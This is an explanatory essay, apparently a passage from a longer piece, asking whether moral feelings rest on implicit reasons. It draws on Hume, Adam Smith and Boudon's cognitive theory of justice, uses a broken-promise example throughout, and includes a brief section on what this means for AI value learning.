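# Do moral feelings rest on implicit reasons, and what follows for AI systems that learn human values?

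## What does it mean to say that a moral feeling rests on reasons?

Moral sentiments, such as indignation, guilt or the sense that a wage is unfair, are feelings of approval or disapproval towards a person's conduct or character, or towards an institution. People often have these feelings before they have any argument for them, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how to explain them. One view is that they are reactions, like a shiver in the cold, and another is that they are closer to conclusions, which people draw from considerations they never go through one by one. The sociologist Raymond Boudon defended the second view. In *Explaining the Feelings of Justice*, Boudon and Betton (1999) argued that people endorse "X is fair" much as they endorse "X is true", because the statement seems to them to rest on strong reasons, even if they do not perceive those reasons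 explicitly.

Suppose Ben promises to drive Ana to a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning. He doesn't come or call, and that evening a cousin tells her that he stayed at home to watch a football match. Ana feels indignant, which is a moral sentiment. She also judges that Ben acted wrongly. That judgment, apart from any reason she might give for it, is her verdict. Sentiment and verdict usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Ana may still think Ben acted wrongly long after her anger has gone, and someone brought up to think Sunday work sinful may feel guilty about it while judging that there is nothing wrong with it.

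A reason, as the term is used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of some response. Philosophers have mostly discussed reasons for acting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) notes that there seem to be reasons for feelings too: a coming election can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse. Ben's promise and the triviality of what kept him at home count in favour of indignation, if anything does. An implicit reason is a consideration that helps to produce a verdict or a feeling although the person has not put it into words. Ana would say "he promised" at once. She might take longer to mention that she had turned down another lift because of his offer, or that he had all morning to ring her, but these facts may have added to her anger from the start.

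Sometimes people feel that someone acted wrongly but can't readily give a reason such as "he promised". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) retells an example from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J., a handyman, spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows, work that would normally cost more than six hundred euros. The neighbour's wife cooks lunch for her husband and offers J. nothing. J. doesn't ask for payment. A few days later the neighbour says it would be fun to take a scuba diving course together, at about 150 euros. J. answers that he would love to but doesn't have the money, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people who hear this dislike the neighbour immediately, but it takes some work to say what he did wrong, since he had agreed to nothing and J. had asked for nothing. If moral feelings rest on implicit reasons, this dislike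 should be an example.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who remarks that Ana's indignation rests on reasons might mean any of these:

- Something that Ana holds as a reason caused her indignation. She had taken in that Ben gave his word and then stayed at home for a match, and this angered her because it seemed to her to count against him.
- An unconscious rule produced the indignation. Some process in her mind classified the event as a promise broken without excuse and delivered disapproval, whether or not she would recognise the rule or accept it.
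- Ana, or somebody else, could find a reason for the indignation afterwards.
- The indignation responds to a consideration that really is a good reason for indignation.

Philosophers of action make related distinctions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him to kill her, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, since she is faithful. Ana would be in a similar position if Ben had been in a hospital bed on Tuesday after a car crash and the cousin had invented the match. Her indignation would still have a cause that she holds as a reason, and she could still explain herself, but Ben would have given her no good reason to be indignant.

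The natural way to test whether a consideration caused a feeling is to change only that consideration and see whether the feeling changes. If Ana hears about the crash and her anger disappears, then Ben's lack of an excuse had partly caused it. Even young children distinguish between excuses. Neuroscience News' *Broken Promises* reports research by Leon Li and Michael Tomasello in which children of three to five could tell good excuses for breaking a promise from bad ones. Forgetting is a less clear excuse than a crash, and *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) found that its moral standing depends on whether people think the lapse could have been prevented. An aversion to disappointment alone would not vary with the excuse.

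But discriminating between cases is not enough for holding a reason, since a thermostat discriminates between temperatures and holds no reasons. For Ana to hold Ben's lack of an excuse as a reason, she has to treat it as relevant. She would accept the crash as a defence, expect others to accept it too, and offer something similar when she lets someone down herself. In *Illuminating Reasons*, the philosophers Horgan and Timmons suggest looking for this with probe questions, and they compare moral judgment to getting a joke. Someone who gets a moderately sophisticated joke grasps a good deal of background in an instant, with hardly any of it consciously in mind, and can answer questions about it straight away. People can likewise answer questions about the background to a moral judgment, and they experience their answers as relevant to its justification.

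This is weaker evidence than Horgan and Timmons take it to be, because a person who made up a plausible justification on the spot would probably find it relevant too. Answers to probe questions are stronger evidence when they predict something further. For example, if Ana says the missing phone call angered her most, she should be less angry in a version of Tuesday in which Ben does call.

Evidence for an unconscious rule requires a pattern across many verdicts, including verdicts on new cases built to test the rule, from people who cannot state it. Horgan and Timmons (2007), in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, hold that the information in moral principles is part of the standing structure of a person's cognitive system and operates automatically. On their account, such principles are also part of the person's justification for the verdict. But a rule can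 fit a person's verdicts without being one of her reasons. If Ana were reliably angrier when the person who let her down was poorer than she was, and would be ashamed to learn this, status would be shaping her indignation without being a reason she holds, let alone a good one.

People can easily give reasons for a moral feeling afterwards, but their doing so is weak evidence that the feeling rested on those reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral reasoning mostly defends a gut reaction that is already there, as a lawyer defends a client, so he would expect Ana to answer fluently. If she could give no reason, that would also be weak evidence that she had none. Some people hold to a moral verdict while admitting that they can give no reason for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sentimentalism,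 the philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that the evidence that these people lack reasons is very thin. They may be responding to a consideration that they cannot immediately put into words, and what they say later may be an attempt to do so.

No experiment alone could establish that a feeling responds to a good reason, because part of that claim is moral. The moral question here is whether breaking a promise counts against Ben and, if so, why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises sorts the usual theories by what they take to be the source of the obligation: a special power to bind oneself, a social convention, the expectations that a promise creates, or a joint commitment. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts philosophers who derive the obligation from a duty to follow the rules of a social practice with others who think that breaking a promise directly wrongs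 the person whose expectations are disappointed. Ana can know that a broken promise is a reason for complaint without knowing which theory explains it.

The rest of the claim is causal, and psychology does bear on that part. A good reason might exist, and Ana might even cite it, while her feeling has nothing to do with it. If she has resented Ben for months and would have been indignant at him whatever he did on Tuesday, then the broken promise is a good reason for indignation, but her indignation doesn't rest on it. Her feeling is right only by luck, like the belief of someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock.

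People can also respond to a good reason without ever being able to say what it was. The philosopher Garrett Cullity calls this "stupid goodness", and means it kindly. In *The Many Moral Rationalisms*, a review of the 2018 collection that includes Cullity's essay, Kirkham reports that Cullity values the ability to articulate moral reasons but thinks it sometimes gets in the way of responding directly to another person. If Cullity is right, testing what people can say is a poor way to tell whether they are responding to good reasons.

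Boudon's thesis is mainly about what causes a moral feeling. The reasons only have to seem strong to the person, so they can be mistaken, as Othello's were. Boudon's view differs from one that posits only an unconscious rule, because the consideration has to matter to the person as a reason. It also differs from Haidt's, because the reason has to have contributed to the feeling before anyone asked for one.

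### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Moral sentimentalists give emotions and desires the leading role in morality, but they disagree about what that role is. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that people think Ben did wrong because of how they feel about what he did. Constitutive sentimentalists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls judgment sentimentalists, are concerned with what the thought "Ben did wrong" consists in. Some say that it consists, at least partly, in disapproval of what Ben did. Others say that it is a belief about disapproval, such as the belief that any informed and impartial observer would disapprove. The explanatory and constitutive positions are logically independent. Someone could come to disapprove through a long chain of reasoning, and the resulting moral judgment might still consist only in the disapproval.

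Moral rationalists give the leading role to reason, and they too disagree about what this involves. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), the collection that Kirkham reviews, distinguishes four theses: that reason is the source of moral judgment, that the conclusions of practical reason constitute moral requirements, that people can know those requirements a priori (without relying on experience), and that the requirements entail valid reasons for action. Immanuel Kant is the standard example. According to *Moral Judgment*, by Nado, Kelly and Stich, he held that all moral requirements derive from a principle of rationality. Psychologists use "rationalist" more narrowly, for someone who thinks that reasoning generally produces moral judgments, as opposed to an intuitionist like Haidt. Even this narrower view does not require conscious deliberation. The philosopher Joshua May counts rapid and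 unconscious inference as reasoning, and thinks that much moral judgment works this way.

The thesis that moral feelings rest on implicit reasons does not fit neatly under either rationalism or sentimentalism. It resembles psychological rationalism because it traces moral verdicts to considerations. But it is about feelings as much as verdicts, and it leaves the nature of moral judgment open, so a constitutive sentimentalist can accept all of it. It also does not imply that moral requirements can be known a priori or that they derive from rationality alone. Adam Smith's case shows how little the labels help. Historians of philosophy class him as a sentimentalist because he explained moral approval by the sympathy of an imagined impartial spectator, while Boudon and Betton name him as an early user of their own "cognitivist" theory, on which moral feelings rest on reasons.

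Explanatory sentimentalism is harder to compare with the thesis. The two conflict if explanatory sentimentalism means that affect produces verdicts with no sensitivity to reasons, but many explanatory sentimentalists claim much less. David Hume thought that sentiment gives the final verdict, but he allowed that "much reasoning should precede" it to establish the facts and draw the necessary distinctions. The contemporary philosopher Shaun Nichols holds that a person may make a particular judgment by applying a rule, without feeling anything at the time, provided that emotion backs the rule. Both views allow Ana's anger to depend on whether Ben had an excuse.

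The remaining dispute is about the last step, from "he gave his word and stayed at home for a match" to "that was wrong". May thinks that people make this step by inference, guided by general principles about which features of an act matter morally. Sentimentalists answer that emotion is needed. Their main argument is that people condemn the sort of thing that independently arouses negative emotion in them, and that apes get angry at some of the same things without moral principles. A rationalist would have to treat this overlap as a coincidence, unless anger is itself a way of registering that someone has behaved badly. If it is, the overlap is unsurprising and supports sentimentalism much less.

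### Value learning

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or explanations, so that an AI system can act on those values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value, and treat identifying a society's values as a separate task. One difficulty is that different values can produce the same behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Another difficulty is that people never show their attitudes to most of the outcomes they care about. De Font-Reaulx has never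 had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he would not want one there.

Ana's verdict on Ben raises the same problem. If it is a brute reaction, a learner can only collect more of her reactions and guess at new cases by their similarity to old ones. If it is a conclusion from premises (he gave his word, she relied on it, he had no decent excuse), the learner can predict what she would think of a driver who missed the appointment because he had stopped to help at a crash, and can tell that she should drop the verdict if the cousin was lying. Papers disagree about how much of this a learner could get from choices alone. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself, whereas *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences alone carry no further information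 about the things preferred. De Font-Reaulx's argument would also need an addition to cover Ana's verdict, because he explains values as means to more basic values, as when people value a vaccination because they value not having flu, and "he promised" need not be a means to anything. His method would carry over only if such reasons are connected regularly enough for a learner to infer one from another.

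## What did Hume and Adam Smith think moral feelings are made of?

David Hume and Adam Smith both held that nobody could find anything right or wrong without feeling, but that a person must often learn a good deal before the right feeling can arise. Hume set out his theory in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and returned to it in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* followed in 1759. Since Boudon claims Smith as a forerunner, it matters to his case whether Smith took moral feelings to be conclusions or only reactions that depend on what a person knows.

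### Hume's argument that morality comes from sentiment

Morality moves people. They pay debts because they think they ought to, and they leave other people's money alone because taking it would be unjust. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise*, concluded from this that moral distinctions cannot come from reason, because reason alone never moves anyone. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, restates the argument in modern terms, roughly like this:

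1. Moral judgments motivate people by themselves.
2. Reasoning alone does not motivate.
3. So moral judgments cannot be conclusions of reasoning.

Hume gives two arguments for the second premise. The first is that reason discovers truth and falsehood, but a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false and reason can't contradict it. The second is that reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers facts from experience, and neither kind moves anyone to act by itself. Ben can work out that leaving at nine would get Ana to the hospital in time, but this won't make him get up from the sofa unless he cares whether she gets there.

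Kantians object that Hume has left out a kind of reasoning that settles what to aim at and can move people without any prior desire. Kauppinen thinks they still have to explain why this process counts as reasoning and how it reaches definite conclusions about ends. He also finds what seems a more serious gap in Hume's argument, which is that reasoning might produce a moral judgment that then motivates people. Hume rules this out by saying that an active principle can never rest on an inactive one, but he doesn't defend the claim. Someone who believes in implicit reasons can therefore agree that moral judgments move people and still hold that people reach them by inference.

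Hume's other argument is that an act's wrongness is found in our disapproval of it. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, you will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but you won't find the vice until you notice your own disapproval. He also denies that the vice lies in a relation between the parties. A sapling that grows up under its parent oak and eventually kills it stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume answers the objection that the sapling has no will by saying that a will only causes the killing and does not alter the relations.

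The tree is a poor example of ingratitude, even by Hume's own later account. *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, describes ingratitude as a response to goodwill that one person has expressed and the other knows about, and a sapling can't know of any goodwill. The appendix also contains a better example. A man who repays kindness with ill will and a man who repays ill will with kindness both return the opposite of what they received, but people condemn the first and often praise the second. If the rationalist replies that only the first breaks a rule of right, Hume asks how we discover that rule by reason. If we do so by examining which acts are right, the explanation is circular.

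So in Hume's view, Ana feels a particular kind of displeasure when she considers what Ben did, and in feeling it she finds his conduct bad, without inferring that it is. Hume adds that this feeling is often so calm that people mistake it for a thought. A month later, Ana is no longer angry but still thinks that Ben did wrong. Hume could say that she feels a mild disapproval and mistakes it for a purely intellectual judgment.

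### The work Hume leaves for reason

Hume allows that reasoning can come before the final moral sentiment and can also correct it. In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, he compares moral judgment to the appreciation of the finer arts, where argument can correct a mistaken taste. He also gives the rationalists a good example from the criminal courts. A defendant first denies the facts and then argues that the act would have been lawful even if he had done it. Hume has the rationalist ask why we should suppose that some other faculty settles the second point, since reason plainly settles the first.

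Hume argues in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* that people must establish the facts before they can properly blame anyone. Nobody can tell whether a killer is a criminal without knowing whether the dead man attacked him. People excuse Oedipus for killing his father, Laius, because he could not have known who Laius was. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. People detest him because they feel something he had stopped feeling, not because they know a fact he missed. Ben would be closer to Oedipus if he had misheard the day of the appointment, but he knew everything relevant and didn't care enough.

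Hume also argues that reasons come to an end. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he may say that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume thinks people also want virtue for its own sake, so their desire for it must rest on some sentiment. This argument limits what implicit reasons can explain, but it doesn't show that there are none. Ana may have several reasons for being indignant at Ben even if she cannot say why it is bad to let down someone who depends on you.

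Reason is also needed because feelings depend on a person's position. Hume traces moral approval to sympathy, by which he means the passing of feelings from one person to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he points out that nobody perceives another person's passion directly. We infer it from its causes or effects, and the idea then becomes a feeling of our own. For example, someone who sees the bandages laid out and the irons heating for an operation feels pity and terror before the surgery begins.

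Sympathy of this kind is stronger for friends than for strangers, but people approve of the same qualities in China as in England. Hume's explanation is that people would constantly contradict one another if they judged only from their own position, so they learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". A master may feel more warmly toward his loyal servant than toward Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about. He doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would feel even more warmly toward Brutus if he were as close to him. We correct for distance in a similar way when we say that a face is no less beautiful from twenty paces than it was nearby.

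Hume admits that people's feelings often don't adjust to the common point of view, and that people then correct only their language. This is a large concession, because the verdict then reflects a feeling that the person would have from that point of view but may not actually have. Kauppinen finds Hume's remarks on this ambiguous, but thinks he is probably best read as a cognitivist, for whom a moral judgment is a belief about how a trait would make us feel if we considered it from the common point of view. Such a belief can be true or false, but it leaves open whether the feelings themselves are based on reasons.

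For a feeling to rest on reasons, it also has to be about the right thing. Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, argues that Hume's moral sentiments are assessments of people and involve no desire. She thinks this matches the experience of judging people, since she can admire the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner without wanting to run. For Hume, the broken promise would cause the disapproval, which would then be directed at Ben. Cohon finds his account of how a feeling comes to be about a particular person or action too broad, and thinks Smith's may be better.

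### Smith's spectator at work

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, starts from the fact that we cannot directly feel what another person feels, even if that person is our brother on the rack. We can form an idea of his pain only by imagining ourselves in his place, which produces a weaker version of the same feeling in us. Smith calls this fellow-feeling sympathy, and he uses the word for sharing any passion, including joy and resentment as well as sorrow.

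Suppose Ana's coworker Carla finds her on Wednesday shouting into Ben's voicemail. Carla hasn't heard about the promise. Smith predicts that she won't share Ana's anger and will side with Ben for the moment. Seeing someone furious tends to turn us against them, because we don't know what provoked them and can easily imagine being the target of their anger.

Then Ana explains, and Carla puts herself in Ana's situation. Smith insists that Carla must imagine being Ana, not just being herself in Ana's circumstances. Carla is healthy and owns a car, so a missed lift would hardly bother her. Later in the book, Smith says that the sympathiser must change "persons and characters" as well as circumstances, which is how a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. So Carla has to imagine being ill and dependent on Ben, and having turned down another offer because of his.

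Carla now feels some resentment herself, and she compares it with the resentment Ana shows. If the two match, she approves of Ana's anger as suited to its cause. In Smith's theory, approving of someone's passion is the same as observing that we entirely sympathise with it. If Ana were planning to get Ben sacked, Carla probably couldn't share that much anger, and she would think it excessive.

Carla's feeling never matches Ana's exactly, because Carla knows that she isn't the one who missed the appointment, and the thought keeps weakening what she feels. Ana wants Carla's sympathy and has some idea of how the matter looks to Carla, so she calms down a little. She would calm down more in front of strangers, because people expect less sympathy from strangers than from friends. Smith compares the result to musical notes that harmonize without being the same, and he thinks this is enough for people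 to live together.

So far Carla has judged the propriety of Ana's anger, meaning its fitness or proportion to what caused it. She can judge the propriety of Ben's conduct in the same way, by putting herself in his place on Tuesday morning. She can enter into his wanting to watch the match, but not into his wanting it so much that a friend's hospital appointment doesn't matter to him.

Smith treats merit separately. It concerns the good or harm that a person's motive aims at or tends to produce, and so whether he deserves reward or punishment. Carla judges Ben's merit through Ana's response. She shares Ana's resentment and does not sympathize with Ben's motive, so she thinks he deserves blame. If a neighbour takes a morning off to drive Ana to a new appointment, Carla will share Ana's gratitude and think the neighbour deserves thanks. Kauppinen notes that the gratitude or resentment a spectator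 shares may be hypothetical. This would explain why people dislike the man who let J. fit his skylight for nothing. They resent it on J.'s behalf, whether or not J. does.

Carla may still have got it wrong, perhaps because Ben once let her down too, or because she is so fond of Ana that she would take her side in anything. Smith's remedy is the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in the quarrel. Smith admires resentment that is no stronger than this observer would feel, in someone who wants no more punishment than the observer would be glad to see. Ana can judge her own anger by the same standard.

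According to Kauppinen, Smith thinks people first learn to judge themselves by sympathising with the reactions of others. They then discover that others are often biased or ignorant of their motives, and that self-love distorts their own view. A mature person therefore asks how a fully informed and impartial spectator would respond. Ben can ask this about himself too. He might persuade Ana to forgive him with a story about a dead battery, but the spectator he imagines would know about the football.

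### How new information gets into the feeling

On Thursday Carla learns that the cousin was lying and that Ben has been in hospital since crashing his car on the way to Ana's. Ana hasn't heard yet and is as angry as the day before. If Carla had caught her anger from Ana, she would stay angry as long as Ana did. Smith's theory predicts instead that Carla's resentment will disappear and that she will start to feel sorry for Ben. She can still understand why Ana is angry, since Ana believes the cousin, but she no longer thinks Ben deserves that anger.

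Smith's general principle is that sympathy arises less from seeing a passion than from seeing the situation that causes it. He thinks that even grief, though a sorrowful face affects us at once, mostly makes us curious until we learn its cause, and that our sympathy is slight until then. He also points to feelings that a spectator can't have caught from the other person, because the other person doesn't have them. We blush for someone who is behaving rudely without realising it, and we pity a man who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing.

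People can even approve of a feeling without sharing it at the time. Smith imagines that a stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we are told he has just heard of his father's death. We may be busy and feel almost nothing, but we still approve of his grief, because we know from experience that such a loss naturally causes such sorrow and that we would sympathise if we stopped to take it in. Our approval rests on a belief about what we would feel, much as it does when Hume's master thinks about Brutus.

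So far Smith and Hume agree, since Hume would also expect Carla to stop blaming Ben when she heard about the crash. Smith differs in putting the relation between a feeling and its cause at the centre of his theory. He complains that recent philosophers had looked mainly at what passions tend to bring about, although in ordinary life people also ask whether the provocation was great enough to justify the anger. Someone who asks this treats the provocation as a reason for the anger and weighs it. Ana does something similar when she lowers her anger to a level that others can go along with, because she has to consider how her grounds for it look to people who weren't let down.

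### Are Smith's moral feelings conclusions?

The word "sentiment" does not settle whether Smith meant feelings or judgments. Jonathan Bennett explains in a note to his edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that in Smith's day the word could mean anything from a feeling to an opinion, and that this book leans strongly towards feelings. Boudon supports his cognitive reading of Smith by emphasising what Smith wrote about wages in *The Wealth of Nations*. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* also contains support for that reading, but one passage seems to contradict it flatly.

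Part of the support comes from Smith's comparison of passions with opinions. He says that if the arguments that convince you also convince me, I necessarily approve of your conviction, and that we approve of passions in just the same way. Ben's behaviour would then support Ana's anger as an argument supports a belief. However, Smith says the same about laughing at a joke, and his test in every case is whether the response agrees with our own. The comparison therefore shows that we judge feelings by whether they suit their objects, but not that we arrive at them by inference.

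Smith's disagreement with Francis Hutcheson is stronger evidence. Hutcheson explained approval by a special moral sense, and he accepted that this sense could no more be virtuous or vicious than eyesight can be black or white. Smith asks us to imagine a man who cheers as a tyrant has an innocent person executed. We would call the man depraved, and think him even worse than the tyrant, who at least has fear or resentment as a motive. The spectator's delight has no cause that anyone could sympathize with. By contrast, we admire a person whose praise and blame are always deserved. If moral feelings can be correct or depraved in this way, they are not much like shivering in the cold.

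Smith also denies that approval is a single special feeling. The approval we give to tenderness feels nothing like the approval we give to a grand and daring act, he says, and our horror at cruelty doesn't resemble our contempt for meanness. He takes approval of an action to have four sources:

- sympathy with the motives of the person who acts;
- sympathy with the gratitude of those who benefit;
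- the observation that the conduct agrees with the general rules by which these sympathies usually work;
- a pleasure in useful arrangements, like the pleasure people take in a well-designed machine.

Smith will let his opponents call anything left over after these a moral sense, provided they can say exactly what it is. His list includes noticing that an action agrees with a rule, which is a kind of thinking, so on his account thought is part of approval.

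Smith argues the other side in Part VII, where he reviews the theories that derive approval from reason. He grants that reason is the source of the general rules of morality and of every judgment we make using them. But he finds it "altogether absurd and unintelligible" to suppose that "the first perceptions of right and wrong" come from reason, even in the particular cases from which we learn the rules. He says they come from "immediate sense and feeling". His argument is close to Hume's about ultimate ends: reason can show that one thing is a means to another, but it cannot make anything pleasing or displeasing for its own sake. He thinks Hutcheson had already proved this conclusively.

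This is hard to reconcile with the claim that moral feelings are conclusions from beginning to end. Smith says people first find, over many cases, that some kinds of conduct please them and others displease them, and then form general rules by induction. They use these rules to regulate most of their moral judgments, which would otherwise vary with their health and mood. Ana has been breaking promises and suffering from broken ones since childhood, so a rule about promises may well have shaped her indignation at Ben before she put anything into words. That would make the rule an implicit reason. But Smith would say the rule itself rests on occasions when she felt something she had not inferred from any rule.

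However, "immediate" need not mean that nothing comes before the feeling. Carla has to learn about the promise, imagine being Ana and compare two degrees of resentment before she approves of anything, and Smith is unlikely to have forgotten this by Part VII. There he denies that reasoning alone could lead her to approve. Carla compares Ana's resentment with the resentment she feels, or knows she would feel, in Ana's place, and without the latter she would have nothing to compare with Ana's. So the passage is compatible with the weaker claim that moral feelings depend on considerations a person treats as relevant, but it contradicts the stronger claim that people get from those considerations to approval by inference alone.

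Recent scholars mostly agree. Kauppinen takes approval in Smith's theory to be the pleasure of perceiving that one's own response agrees with another's. On this reading, approval is a feeling, but it contains a perception and can therefore be mistaken. Cohon classes Smith as a sentimentalist, in contrast to cognitive theories, on which calling someone a villain simply attributes a property to him. She objects that Smith builds too much desire into some central moral evaluations. Resentment, for example, includes a desire for its object to suffer, but one can think that Catiline, who conspired against the Roman republic, was a villain without wanting anything to happen to him now. Smith would reply that we sympathise with the resentment of the people Catiline endangered, but probably not everyone who condemns Catiline feels even that.

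Smith also makes an argument in Part VII that counts against careless appeals to implicit reasons. Followers of Hobbes said we approve of virtue because it helps hold society together. Smith says readers find this explanation so delightful that they seldom notice that the thought had never occurred to them before, and so cannot be the reason they had always approved of virtue. The inference is a little too quick, because people can be surprised to learn of a grammatical rule they have followed all their lives. But following a rule in that way is not the same as holding it as a reason. If a theorist told Ana that she was indignant because broken promises weaken the institution of promising, and this was news to her, Smith's objection would have some force. It would have much less against the suggestion that she was angry because Ben had all morning to phone, which she knew on Tuesday and would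 admit as soon as someone mentioned it.

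## How does Boudon derive shared moral feelings from unspoken reasons?

Before he turned to moral feelings, Boudon spent years asking why people accept false ideas. *Why I became a sociologist* (2009) explains that he distrusted the usual appeal to unconscious forces, because the only evidence for such forces was the effects they were supposed to explain. Scientists of the past also believed many false things, and nobody thinks that hidden forces were behind all of them. People long thought that stress causes stomach ulcers, for example, because the two seemed to go together, which turned out to be a poor reason. Boudon concluded that true and false beliefs come from the same ordinary thinking, and he then asked whether beliefs about what is good or fair do too.

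### The cognitive equilibrium principle

His answer is what he calls the cognitive equilibrium principle. In *“Analytical sociology” and the explanation of beliefs*, Boudon (2012) writes that people believe something is true, good or legitimate as soon as they feel that it rests on a set of acceptable reasons, provided they see no better set of reasons for a different belief. Ana's belief that Ben acted wrongly meets both conditions on Tuesday evening. Her reasons are the promise and the football match, and nobody has given her a different account of the day.

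Boudon means the principle to cover beliefs about facts and beliefs about values alike. One of his factual examples comes from Max Weber, who asked why Roman peasants resisted Christianity and other monotheistic cults from the Middle East while army officers and civil servants were drawn to them. Weber answered that peasants lived with the uncertainty of nature, which did not look to them like the work of a single will. Officers and civil servants thought that a religion with one god expressed the principles on which the Empire ran. Boudon thinks that people who call a wage unfair have similarly combined a principle they accept with some facts they take for granted.

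The parallel is about how people come to accept statements and doesn't extend to checking them. Opp (2014), in *The Explanation of Everything*, a detailed critique of Boudon's theory, notes that nobody can confirm a statement such as "the state should support the poor" by comparing it with the world. Boudon still holds that the reasons for a value judgment can be objectively strong. He thinks Europeans have come to reject the death penalty because it is cruel, deters poorly and makes judicial errors irreversible. Evidence can help settle how well the penalty deters crime but not whether cruelty counts against a punishment, so at least one premise has to be a value judgment that people already accept.

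People have usually not spelled out the reasons that Boudon attributes to them. Weber wondered why the Pharisees believed in the immortality of the soul and the Sadducees did not. The Pharisees were mainly shopkeepers and businessmen, so fair exchange mattered a great deal to them, and they found it easy to accept that people's conduct would receive a fair return after death. The Sadducees, who supplied the political and religious elites, saw immortality as a strange foreign idea. Boudon does not suppose that any Pharisee went through this argument. He calls such reasons metaconscious, meaning that a person does not have them in mind at the moment but can retrieve them more or less easily. He thinks people are only half aware of their reasons because they concentrate on their goals.

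This separates Boudon from Marx and from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom he reads as holding that social structures systematically mislead people about their own motives. It also means he could be refuted. If a Pharisee had thought it over and found that his belief had nothing to do with fair exchange, Weber's explanation would have been wrong about him. Nobody can ask a Pharisee now, and most of Boudon's historical examples have the same problem.

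Reasons must also be transsubjective, Boudon's term for reasons that a person thinks others in the same situation would accept. Opp takes the word to mean that many people do accept them, but Boudon's definition requires only the impression that they would. A person can say "I'd like more money" without that impression, but someone who says "we deserve more money" is making a claim on other people and would be disturbed if nobody else could understand why.

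According to Boudon, a whole society can share a moral feeling because many of its members reach the same conclusion. People in the same situation know roughly the same facts, and each looks for reasons the others could accept. Boudon applies this to "ideal-typical" individuals, who are simplified, typical members of a group. He allows that interests, prejudices and passions will lead some real people to other conclusions.

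The principle explains beliefs better than feelings. According to Opp, Boudon held that sentiments of justice have an affective side and that nothing is more painful than injustice. Someone who concludes that a wage is unfair will plausibly also be upset about it. But people often agree that something is unjust without minding much, and the principle doesn't explain why some judgments of injustice upset people and others don't.

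### Weber's value rationality and rational choice theory

Boudon presents the theory as an elaboration of Weber's. Minner, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Emotions*, lists Weber's four types of social action: purposive rationality, value rationality, tradition or habit, and affective action. A person acts from purposive, or instrumental, rationality when she chooses a means that suits her goal. Value-rational action, in Weber's definition, comes from a conscious belief that some way of acting is valuable in itself, whatever it achieves. A man who returns a wallet full of cash when nobody would have known he had found it is acting value-rationally if he returns it because he thinks keeping it would be wrong. He still has to choose whether to post it or deliver it in person, so his action is also partly instrumental. In Boudon's reading of Weber, social action always has both dimensions.

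Boudon (1999), in *La « rationalité axiologique »*, proposes to read Weber's notion of value-rationality as the outline of a theory of normative feelings. Many social scientists have rejected the idea that a value could be rational. Bertrand Russell wrote that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends, and the economist Herbert Simon called reason "a gun for hire". If they are right, a sociologist can only record people's values or look for non-rational causes of them, such as upbringing. On Boudon's reading, people are axiologically rational when they have good reasons for a value judgment, and those reasons, such as "He promised", need not concern the means to anything. Weber's value-rational person is conscious of the value she acts on, but Boudon departs from him by allowing that she may never have put it into words.

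Boudon argues mainly against rational choice theory, which James Coleman and other sociologists took from economics. He describes it as treating people's reasons as basically egoistic and instrumental. His own theory of ordinary rationality allows for such reasons, but also for impersonal ones and for cognitive ones, which concern whether an idea is correct. This makes rational choice theory a special case of his theory. The difference matters most when people have views about someone else's wage. A London draper gains nothing if a Newcastle miner earns more, and he may lose a little when he buys coal. If he still thinks the miner should earn more, self-interest is unlikely to explain his view.

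Opp discusses another of Boudon's examples, from C. Wright Mills's *White Collar*. Clerks who did similar work for equal pay had violent conflicts over who sat closer to a source of heat or light, though little comfort was at stake. Boudon explains that the clerks believed rewards should match contributions, so a better seat assigned by a supervisor looked to the others like an injustice.

Opp replies that this is a problem only for a narrow version of rational choice theory, in which people are egoists. In the wide version, which he defends, people can care about others or want to follow norms, and they choose whatever seems best to them. This version can describe the clerks, but it has to assume that they care about equal treatment, and Boudon is trying to explain why they do.

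### Why miners should earn more than soldiers

Boudon's central example is about eighteenth-century wages. He claims that people in Britain at the time took it as self-evident that miners should earn more than soldiers, and that this feeling was the conclusion of an "implicit system of reasons". He gives the reasons in his 2012 article, and Opp reports a slightly fuller version from Boudon's last paper. Together they come to this:

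1. People who make equal contributions should receive equal rewards.
2. Miners and soldiers make roughly equal contributions, because both jobs take little training and both involve a risk of death.
3. Rewards include honour as well as money.
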